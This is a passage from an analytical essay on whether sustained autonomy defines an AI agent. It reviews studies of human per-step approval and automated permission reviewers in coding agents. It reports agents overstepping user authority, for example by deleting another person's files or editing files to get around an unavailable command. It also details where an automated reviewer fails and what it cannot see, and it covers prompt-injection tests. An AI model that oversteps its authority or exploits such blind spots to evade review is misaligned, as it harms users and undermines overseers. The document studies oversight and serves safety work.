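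An agent can also run for a long time with a short horizon. METR, for example, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, an agent that handles customer complaints around the clock may go for weeks without a human decision, although no single complaint would take an employee more than a few minutes.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. In those jobs, an agent may need to ask a person a question long before it reaches the limit of its ability.

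Anthropic compared that horizon of nearly five hours with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile of turns. It concluded that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, though it acknowledged that the two measures are not directly comparable. The five hours measure how long the task would take a person. If the model works several times faster, the same task might take it an hour or so, which is not far from the longest turns. The median turn of 45 seconds is better evidence for the conclusion, though many of those turns may have been short because the user had asked for something small.

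## The argument that sustained autonomy defines an agent

Figures on unattended running show how independently people let agents work, but not whether that independence is what makes a system an agent. MLflow's guide calls independence the key distinction. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an autonomous AI agent as software in which a language model keeps a persistent state, plans several steps towards a user's goal, uses tools, and has enough autonomy to permit "action without per-step human approval".

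*ASTELD* gives little reason for the last condition. It excludes chatbots because they lack tools and a persistent state, RAG systems because they lack planning and action, and traditional automation because it doesn't use AI. None of these exclusions depends on approval. A fuller argument has four premises:

1. A useful definition of an agent marks who or what determines what happens.
2. Neither the loop nor tool use marks this alone.
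3. Under per-step approval, a person's decision stands between each of the system's choices and its effect.
4. Without per-step approval, over many steps, the system's own choices set the course of events.

Under this argument, a system with sustained autonomy is itself the agent, while a system that needs approval for every step is an instrument of the person who approves.

### Who determines what happens

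Premise 1 has some support in ordinary language. Franklin and Graesser noticed that people use "agent" both for one who acts and for one who acts in place of another with permission, as a lawyer does for a client. The second use depends on the first, since nobody can act for someone else without acting. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) similarly describes agents as autonomous in the sense that "things can be up to them". If every refund is up to the employee, the model looks more like a sophisticated instrument than an agent.

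However, a definition's usefulness depends on who needs it. A developer deciding what to build learns more from Willison's "tools in a loop" than from a theory of who determines what. But a shop manager investigating why a customer received the wrong refund needs to know whether the employee or the model determined it. Premise 1 therefore holds for people who oversee or regulate a system, but not for everyone who uses the word "agent".

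Determining an outcome is also different from being responsible for it. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argue that attributing agency to software does not shift moral responsibility away from people, and compare this to an employer's liability for negligent hiring. Willison goes further and treats accountability as something only people can have. Premise 1 is compatible with both views because it concerns only what determines an outcome.

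There is some experimental evidence about how people judge this. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one story, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses hacking as the means. In the last, the AI also sets the goal, because it has concluded that money would increase its influence. Participants rated how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100:

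| Who chose what | User's average rating | AI's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 48 | 78 |

The ratings reversed when the AI chose the means and did not change significantly when it also chose the goal. In every story, the AI runs without anyone approving its individual actions, including the version where participants saw the user as the main cause. The results suggest that people care who determines what happens, but judge this more by who chooses the means than by whether anyone approves each action.

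The participants were judging fictional scenarios, and a user who explicitly asks for a crime may attract extra blame. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, participants also rated a human as more causal than an AI that had done the same thing, so the ratings depend partly on whether the actor is a human or an AI.

### The loop and tool use

Premise 2 is easy to defend if "loop" means only that a system senses, acts and repeats, since a thermostat does that with a fixed rule. Tool use is even weaker evidence of agency, because a pipeline's designer can decide in advance when the model calls a tool.

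When the model chooses the steps, as in the loop that developers have in mind, the loop does reveal something about who determines what happens. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude recognises that it doesn't know the limit or what other rules might apply, and asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. The user only has to agree, because Claude has already identified the missing information and where to find it.

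A defender of the argument can reply that proposing a step does not determine it. If the user had refused, Claude would not have read the policy. Premise 2 therefore depends on premise 3. If a veto gives the user control over what happens, the model's choice of steps matters less than it seems.

### What a veto controls

Few real systems require approval for every action. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which provides coding agents for scientific computing, the default setting lets an agent read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without approval. The agent must ask before it changes other files or submits a workflow to run. Premise 3 is strictly true only of a harness that requires approval for every action.

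Even then, a veto has limits. Suppose that at step t the model proposes an action aₜ, and the person answers yes or no. The action that takes effect, eₜ, is:

eₜ = aₜ if the person accepts; eₜ = no action if the person rejects

The person can approve or stop only the steps that the model proposes. In the duplicate-charge case, the employee can stop a mistaken refund, but stopping it doesn't explain the temporary hold to the customer. Either the model has to propose that explanation or the employee has to write it.

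An employee can also steer a model by rejecting its proposals. If she gives a reason, the next proposal may be better, and she can continue until the model suggests what she wants. But she has to know what she wants, and after enough refusals it would be quicker to do the job herself.

A veto comes closest to full control when a single action matters and doing nothing is safe. Chan and colleagues cite protocols for lethal autonomous weapons that require a human decision, and say the protocols are meant to ensure that "all agency rests with human controllers". The decision to fire matters far more than anything else such a weapon does, but the weapon may still have selected the target.

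*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a system whose decisions a human can override. In this analysis, the system's decision affects the world only through a second variable, the decision after any override. The paper's method still classifies the system as an agent, and finds that the system's best policy generally depends on how the override works. For instance, if a shop trained its model to close complaints quickly, the model might plan around its approver by learning which refunds the approver usually accepts and proposing those.

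Kenton and colleagues model the human's override as a chance event, so their analysis doesn't show how much control an attentive person has. It still counts against the idea that software is merely an instrument if a person can veto its actions.

### Three unusual approvers

Premise 3 also assumes that approval is a real decision, that a person makes it, and that it comes before the action takes effect. Changing the approver in the shop's software tests each assumption.

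Suppose first that the employee accepts every tool call without reading it. The customer gets the same reply, and the same refund if there is one, as she would from an unattended agent, only a little later. If a definition of an agent should mark who determines what happens, it should treat the two runs alike. Yet only the unattended run has sustained autonomy in the literal sense, because the attended run needs a click at every step. This case is plausible. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the permission requests they receive, although many of those requests are surely harmless.

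The employee's answer did not depend on the proposal. She would have approved a refund of $40,000 as readily as one of $40. A defender might say that her power to refuse is enough, but Premise 3 should require a decision that would have been different if the proposed action had been bad enough. With that amendment, unread approvals no longer count, and the employee's run has sustained autonomy whatever the harness's settings are. The amended condition is harder to check, because a log records the same click whether or not the approver was careful.

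In Claude Code's auto mode, another model approves tool calls instead of a person. This model, a classifier, checks each call and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval.

This reviewer's answers do depend on the proposals, so it passes the test that the employee failed. If it were enough for some decision to come between choice and effect, an agent with a good automated reviewer would be no more autonomous than one with a careful human approver. To explain why the human matters, a defender has to say what "the system" includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any judgement about agency depends on a frame of reference, and that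 choosing a frame includes drawing a boundary around the agent. It borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which an observer can treat a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

The reviewer, like the stick, can be counted as inside or outside the boundary. If the boundary goes around the working model alone, the reviewer is part of the environment and restricts what the model can do. If it goes around both models, the combined software determines what happens, and no person takes part in the decisions. Someone who wants to know whether people are in control should use the wider boundary. In the argument's conclusion, "the system itself" therefore has to mean all of the software.

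Finally, suppose that a person approves once a day. The shop's agent prepares replies and refunds for fifty complaints overnight, but the harness holds them until an employee reviews the batch at nine. The agent may have taken several hundred steps without a human decision before anything reaches a customer. Similarly, research agents at the self-driving company Nuro work overnight to improve test scores and return finished code changes for review by morning.

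Franklin and Graesser wrote that systems are agents, or not, "with respect to some environment", and sustained autonomy is also relative to an environment. The agent controls its drafts and working files overnight, but it only makes proposals that affect customers, and the employee decides on all fifty. If the refunds went out immediately and she only read a list of them at nine, the interval between reviews would be the same, but she would have had no control over that night's refunds. Autonomy depends on which effects wait for a person's decision. The interval between reviews doesn't show this, because an agent that takes only one action a day could be under per-step approval with a single daily click.

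### Whether many steps set the course

Premise 4 is plausible because choices accumulate. An agent that picks one of five tool calls at each of twenty steps follows one of 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible sequences, and the person who wrote its instructions could have considered very few of them. Each result also becomes input for later choices, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If the shop's model misreads the temporary hold as a payment at its second step, it is likely to issue a refund and send an apology next.

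But many of those sequences produce the same result, and the person who set the goal, the tools and the limits may have ruled out most of the others. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* points out that what is up to an agent always depends on a changing framework of influences, and it describes an agent's autonomy by how that framework restricts it. A restricted system may therefore still determine something, but the restrictions can leave so little open that the number of steps hardly matters. An agent that reads a thousand files and reports their total size affects events less than one that makes a single decision, without approval, to delete them.

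The same point explains why acting without approval is not enough to make something an agent, as the unattended refund pipeline and the thermostat show. Chan and colleagues say of many factory robots that "they are autonomous but do not have agency", because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. That reason is too broad, since it would also exclude an inventive software agent that its developers had confined to a test computer. A more convincing reason is that someone specified the robots' movements in advance and left them little to choose.

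A defender can accept these examples, since sustained autonomy requires a system to choose its own steps, and the pipeline and thermostat do not. But the concession is significant, because this requirement excludes both devices and the absence of approval plays no part.

### Agents that ask permission

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, but Anthropic still called it a coding agent. In its study of agents' autonomy, the company counted any AI system as an agent if it had tools that let it take actions. If these systems are agents while they wait for permission, an agent does not need sustained autonomy.

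Companies do use the word loosely, as some may reply, but researchers with no product to sell use it in the same way. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) classifies a personal assistant that arranges travel and makes calls as an agent, even though it needs the user's confirmation for significant decisions.

Another reply is that the assistant is an agent because it could work without approval, just as a trainee surgeon can operate even when a senior colleague has to agree to each step. This reply defines an agent by what a system can do rather than what it does. Any model that can choose its own steps in a loop would then qualify, whether or not a person had to approve them, and the definition would be hard to distinguish from one based on control flow.

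Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision and avoid the difficulty by reserving "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They regard adjusting agency and adjusting autonomy as different ways to govern agents. Taking away a tool reduces an agent's agency, and requiring approval reduces its autonomy.

It also matters whether the model or its harness causes a pause, which a count of pauses would not show. Anthropic notes that stopping to ask the user a question "is itself a form of agency", because the model could have carried on. A harness that stops before every tool call takes that choice away from the model.

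### One setting

In Claude Code, a user can switch approval modes with a keyboard shortcut. *PegasusAI Studio* has a similar setting for its coding agents. At "assist" they answer questions and propose changes for the user to apply, at "approve" they ask before risky actions, and at "autopilot" they act without confirmation. If sustained autonomy defines an agent, whether the same model with the same tools is an agent depends on the current setting.

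This seems absurd only if being an agent has to be a lasting trait of a model. Other definitions also depend on the surrounding software, since a language model without a harness can't act on anything. Bent remarks that two systems with similar architectures may fall on different sides of the threshold because they are implemented and deployed differently. Anthropic describes autonomy as an "emergent characteristic of a deployment" that depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes to score autonomy from the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. Ordinary words for roles work similarly, since a person can be the driver of a car for one hour and a passenger in it the next.

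A defender can therefore accept the consequence, but can no longer say without qualification that a model or product is an agent. Judging whether a system is an agent must also take into account who can change the setting. *PegasusAI Studio* always asks for approval before an agent writes outside the user's project folders, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. An agent that could change its permissions without approval could give itself sustained autonomy.

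The objection still has some force. Changing the setting does not alter how the model plans, how it interprets results or which goal it pursues, which is much of what people want to know when they ask whether something is an agent. Calling the system "unattended" would describe the change without putting it in a different category.

### Choosing a threshold

A system may also need approval for some actions and not others, so a definition based on approval needs a threshold. Any threshold between the two extremes is a matter of choice. At one extreme, a system is an agent if it can take even one action without approval, so a model that may look up one payment unasked is an agent. At the other, a system is an agent only if none of its actions ever needs approval, so a shop could stop its software from being an agent by requiring a signature for refunds above $10,000, even if no customer ever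 asks for a refund that large.

A concept can be usable without a sharp boundary. People use the word "tall" without agreeing on a height. Abel and colleagues argue that choices about where to draw the line are unavoidable for agency in general, because each of its usual conditions depends on the frame of reference. One condition is that an agent is the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In less obvious cases, the answer depends on which causes the observer includes. If an employee approves a refund that a model proposed, an observer who considers only the final click will name the employee as the source, while one who includes the reasoning behind the proposal will also name the model.

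These choices can depend on what the definition is for. A bank might set the threshold by how much money a system can move without approval, and a hospital by whether the system can change a patient's treatment. This approach works for oversight, but it undermines the claim that sustained autonomy is "the key distinction" between agents and everything else. A defender of that claim would have to find a difference in kind in something that varies by degree and that institutions would measure differently.

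### Rival criteria

The closest alternative defines an agent as a system in which the model chooses the control flow. This definition excludes thermostats and fixed pipelines, includes the assistant that needs permission to act, and classifies a system the same way whatever its approval setting. Carro and Lagnado's results also support it, since participants changed their view of the AI when it chose the means. But it too lacks a clear threshold, because a model can control some steps and not others. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone can prevent an action, so a model that directs its own work while a person checks every payment is as much an agent as one that spends money freely.

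Other criteria are based on goals. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as an agent when it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve something. *Agents and Devices* (2018) turns this into a calculation, assuming that any physical system can be described either as an agent, which pursues goals, or as a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. One procedure finds the goal that best explains the observed behaviour, assuming the system usually takes the best action for that goal and occasionally a random one. Another finds the mechanical rule that best fits the behaviour. The observer then compares how probable the behaviour is under each description.

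Kenton and colleagues object that this considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe behaves as it would if it wanted to reduce the flow of water. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay where it was in a wider pipe.

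Their example of a system that passes is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. It goes the way it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

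If the mouse chooses left, its chance of success is 0.30. When an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. Kenton and colleagues use such interventions to infer which parts of a system make decisions and the goals of those decisions.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch on the device it controls in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training has fixed their policy.

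A language-model agent may pass without further training because it can read about a change. If the shop told its model that the refund tool was sending money to the wrong accounts, a competent model would stop using the tool, with or without an approver. This suggests that the approval and unattended versions are both agents by this test, while the fixed pipeline is not. The test helps predict how a system will behave in new circumstances, which matters a good deal if the system's goal is harmful. It doesn't show whether a person can intervene, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that its result depends on the variables in the causal model.

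Chan and colleagues decline to give a yes-or-no definition. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
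- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another or look a long way ahead.

The paper compares two ways to review the literature on a subject. With a search engine, a person has to enter the queries, choose the papers, read them and write down what matters. A more agentic system needs only the subject and does the rest. Directness of impact is close to acting without approval at each step, so on this account sustained autonomy contributes to agency but doesn't define it. The scheme explains well why an unattended pipeline seems unlike an agent, since it has plenty of direct impact but very little underspecification. But the scheme doesn't weight its factors, so it can't rank a system that plans far ahead but waits for approval against one that plans poorly but acts at once.

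Bent combines a minimum standard with degrees of what she calls "agenticness". To qualify, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, and keep track of the state of its environment. Autonomy is one of five dimensions on which Bent then grades qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced, not a requirement for qualifying. The other four are environmental interaction, complexity of goals, coherence over time, and learning. Lassiter and Bent keep the same five dimensions in their later survey.

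Bent's grades for autonomy depend largely on how well a system copes with errors and surprises, so a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger unasked gets the same intermediate grade as a personal assistant that seeks confirmation for important decisions. This makes the grades a poor guide to how much each system leaves to a person. Bent also applies the minimum standard unevenly. She excludes traditional expert systems partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not a minimum requirement, and she accepts the vacuum cleaner even though it doesn't improve with experience either.

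The table compares the criteria on four cases. Most entries are inferences from each criterion's wording, but Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat themselves.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Unattended refund pipeline | Model that waits for approval | Unattended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained autonomy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model-chosen control flow | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only with its designers | Only with its designers | Probably | Probably |
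| Chan and colleagues | Little agency, despite direct impact | Little agency, despite direct impact | More agency, but less direct impact | Most agency |
| Bent | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### The strongest form of the claim

Sustained autonomy is the only criterion in the table that separates agents from other systems by whether their actions need approval. Approval matters because without it a mistaken refund can reach a customer before anyone has had a chance to stop it. But systems that need approval and systems that don't are so alike that it is better to regard them as the same agent with different approval rules. Control flow better distinguishes agents from other software.

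The strongest claim that can be defended is about how a system is running, and it applies only to systems in which a model chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Such a system acts on its own in a particular environment to the extent that its choices take effect there without a person first reviewing what it is about to do and deciding whether to allow it.

Under this version, a coding assistant that asks permission can be an agent, and approval is a matter of degree. Clicking "approve" without reading the request doesn't count as a human decision, and neither does another model's consent. This version also keeps what is right in premises 3 and 4, since the model's choices determine more of what happens as attentive approval declines. An experimenter can measure whether an approver's decisions depend on the proposed actions by putting a dangerous request among the routine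 ones and recording how often people refuse it.

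## How much human approval of each step catches

In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind, hiding a dangerous request among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, on the same commands.

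The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89.0%.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the others follow by subtraction. The testers would have stopped only six commands that the reviewer missed, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the reviewer had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 that the reviewer allowed, or about 16. They refused six, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to recognise too.

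The gain is small because these testers refused so little. An approver who caught half of the 116 would have raised detection to 94.5%.

People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but careless testers may also have been overrepresented among the late cases, because testers who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

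### What users do with real prompts

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic suspects that many of them approve prompts by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect approver would accept 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a prompt usually concerns a small step in work they have already requested. Still, the rejection rate for plans is good evidence that users don't accept everything Claude proposes.

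Many users have stopped approval prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw.

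The Decoder, reporting on earlier Anthropic data, wrote that new users automatically approve about 20% of sessions and experienced users approve a larger share. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be supervising the agent as it works instead of approving each step.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

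About three-quarters of those respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. That would be sensible, but people probably overstate how careful they are. If users reliably slowed down for dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers should have refused far more than 13.6%, even given that they had less reason to care.

### How the automated reviewer works

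Many tool calls never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect those changes later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the reviewer.

The reviewer first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check objects, the reviewer checks the call again with written reasoning and may allow it. Anthropic tried this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second check reduced that to 0.4%. But the full process also missed more of the 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, 17% compared with 6.6% for the quick check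 alone.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of earlier calls, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without those results, however, the reviewer can miss a mistake they would reveal. In the duplicate-charge case, it would see a customer complaining of two charges and a call to refund one of them. It would not see the payment list, where the second charge is only a hold, so it would have little reason to object to the refund.

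In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

### Limits of Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in longer runs with fewer interruptions. The testers had no stake in the code, so they probably took less care than developers whose own files were at risk. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. The first difference would lower the catch rate and the second would raise it, and the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

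A reviewer's performance also depends on what it blocks by mistake. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands its reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. The earlier figure of 0.4% suggests very few, but it came from an older version of the reviewer and from Anthropic's own staff.

In a second comparison, Anthropic used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

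However, users chose the mode themselves, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, who uses auto mode for ordinary tasks but verifies each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if their approvers are better than the automated reviewer. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

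Outside tests of Anthropic's reviewer did not compare it with human approvers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop.

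### When the user's request is vague

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates in tasks where the user's instructions leave the limits of permission unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such tasks soon after auto mode appeared. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because the reviewer never saw file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Agents often edited the underlying files to get the same result when the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable. Of the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

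Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated these tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and two rival products:

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

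None of the three reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. They were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 unauthorised actions to Claude Code's reviewer, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Claude Code's misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused every request for a slower check, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

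The main difficulty was missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved. Once Yang and colleagues added that only the user's own files were in scope, the reviewer blocked the same action. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers stated the rules, Claude Code's miss rate on its 24 actions fell from 67% to 8%, and it also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

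Human approval has an advantage here that Anthropic's experiment could not show, because the planted commands were dangerous no matter who had asked for them. Whether an agent may delete a particular file can depend on something only the user knows, and an attentive user can apply that knowledge when the prompt appears. Neither study included human approvers, so how often people would do this is unknown.

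Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, since "confirmation fatigue is real", but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic told an outside researcher that auto mode's reviewer was a best-effort convenience rather than a security guarantee. Auto mode is nevertheless now the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

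### Why people stop noticing

Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when automation takes over routine work, operators still have to step in when something goes wrong, but they lose the practice they need to do so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and argue that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on.

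Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has found that vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare problems, declines with extended use of automated systems. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Reliable systems also make people complacent, so they check less. With agents, the result is approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Earlier research similarly found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it.

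Per-step approval does not avoid Bainbridge's problem, even though a person takes part in every step. The agent does the investigating, and the person watches a stream of requests that are nearly all fine. A more reliable agent makes this worse in one respect, because dangerous requests become rarer and each harmless one gives the approver another reason not to read the next.

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful step if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt gave too little information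 for a sound decision in 31. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. The shop's employee would have a similar problem if she had to approve a $40 refund from a prompt that didn't show the status of the two payments.

### How people oversee other agents

People do better in some settings than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

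Several differences could explain the better result. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and improper requests were common enough that participants often had reason to refuse. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%.

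In another group, a model screened the actions first and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the task. The prompts did not recommend a decision, and participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. People in every group reported a high degree of control, so their impressions did not indicate how many of these actions they stopped. Claude Code's auto mode also prompts the user when it can't make progress, so its protection in those cases depends on how the user responds.

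Programmers' confidence was equally misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 programmers working with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The agent's edits took effect immediately, so the experiment tested how well people reviewed finished work, not how well they approved each action. Participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of the 71 tasks where it passed the automatic checks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

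Skill in Python helped people resolve the hidden faults, but frequent use of agents did not. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the faults, and advanced programmers resolved 57%. This supports Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to know the underlying work, although Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether using agents had eroded anyone's skill.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task. During a long run of harmless prompts, an approver sees no failures that might renew this care.

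In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. The method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected their ability to correct the ones they saw. Plan-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions, which fits Anthropic's finding that users push back on plans much more than on prompts.

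People who rarely refuse a step may still contribute a lot to an agent's work, though an approval prompt uses little of what they know. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which agents performed better with people steering them than alone.

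### Careful approvers

Anthropic's experiment measured how hired testers typically approve actions, and a careful user can do much better. Anthropic included some of the 52 real cases it used to test its reviewer because an employee had refused the action. When the company introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

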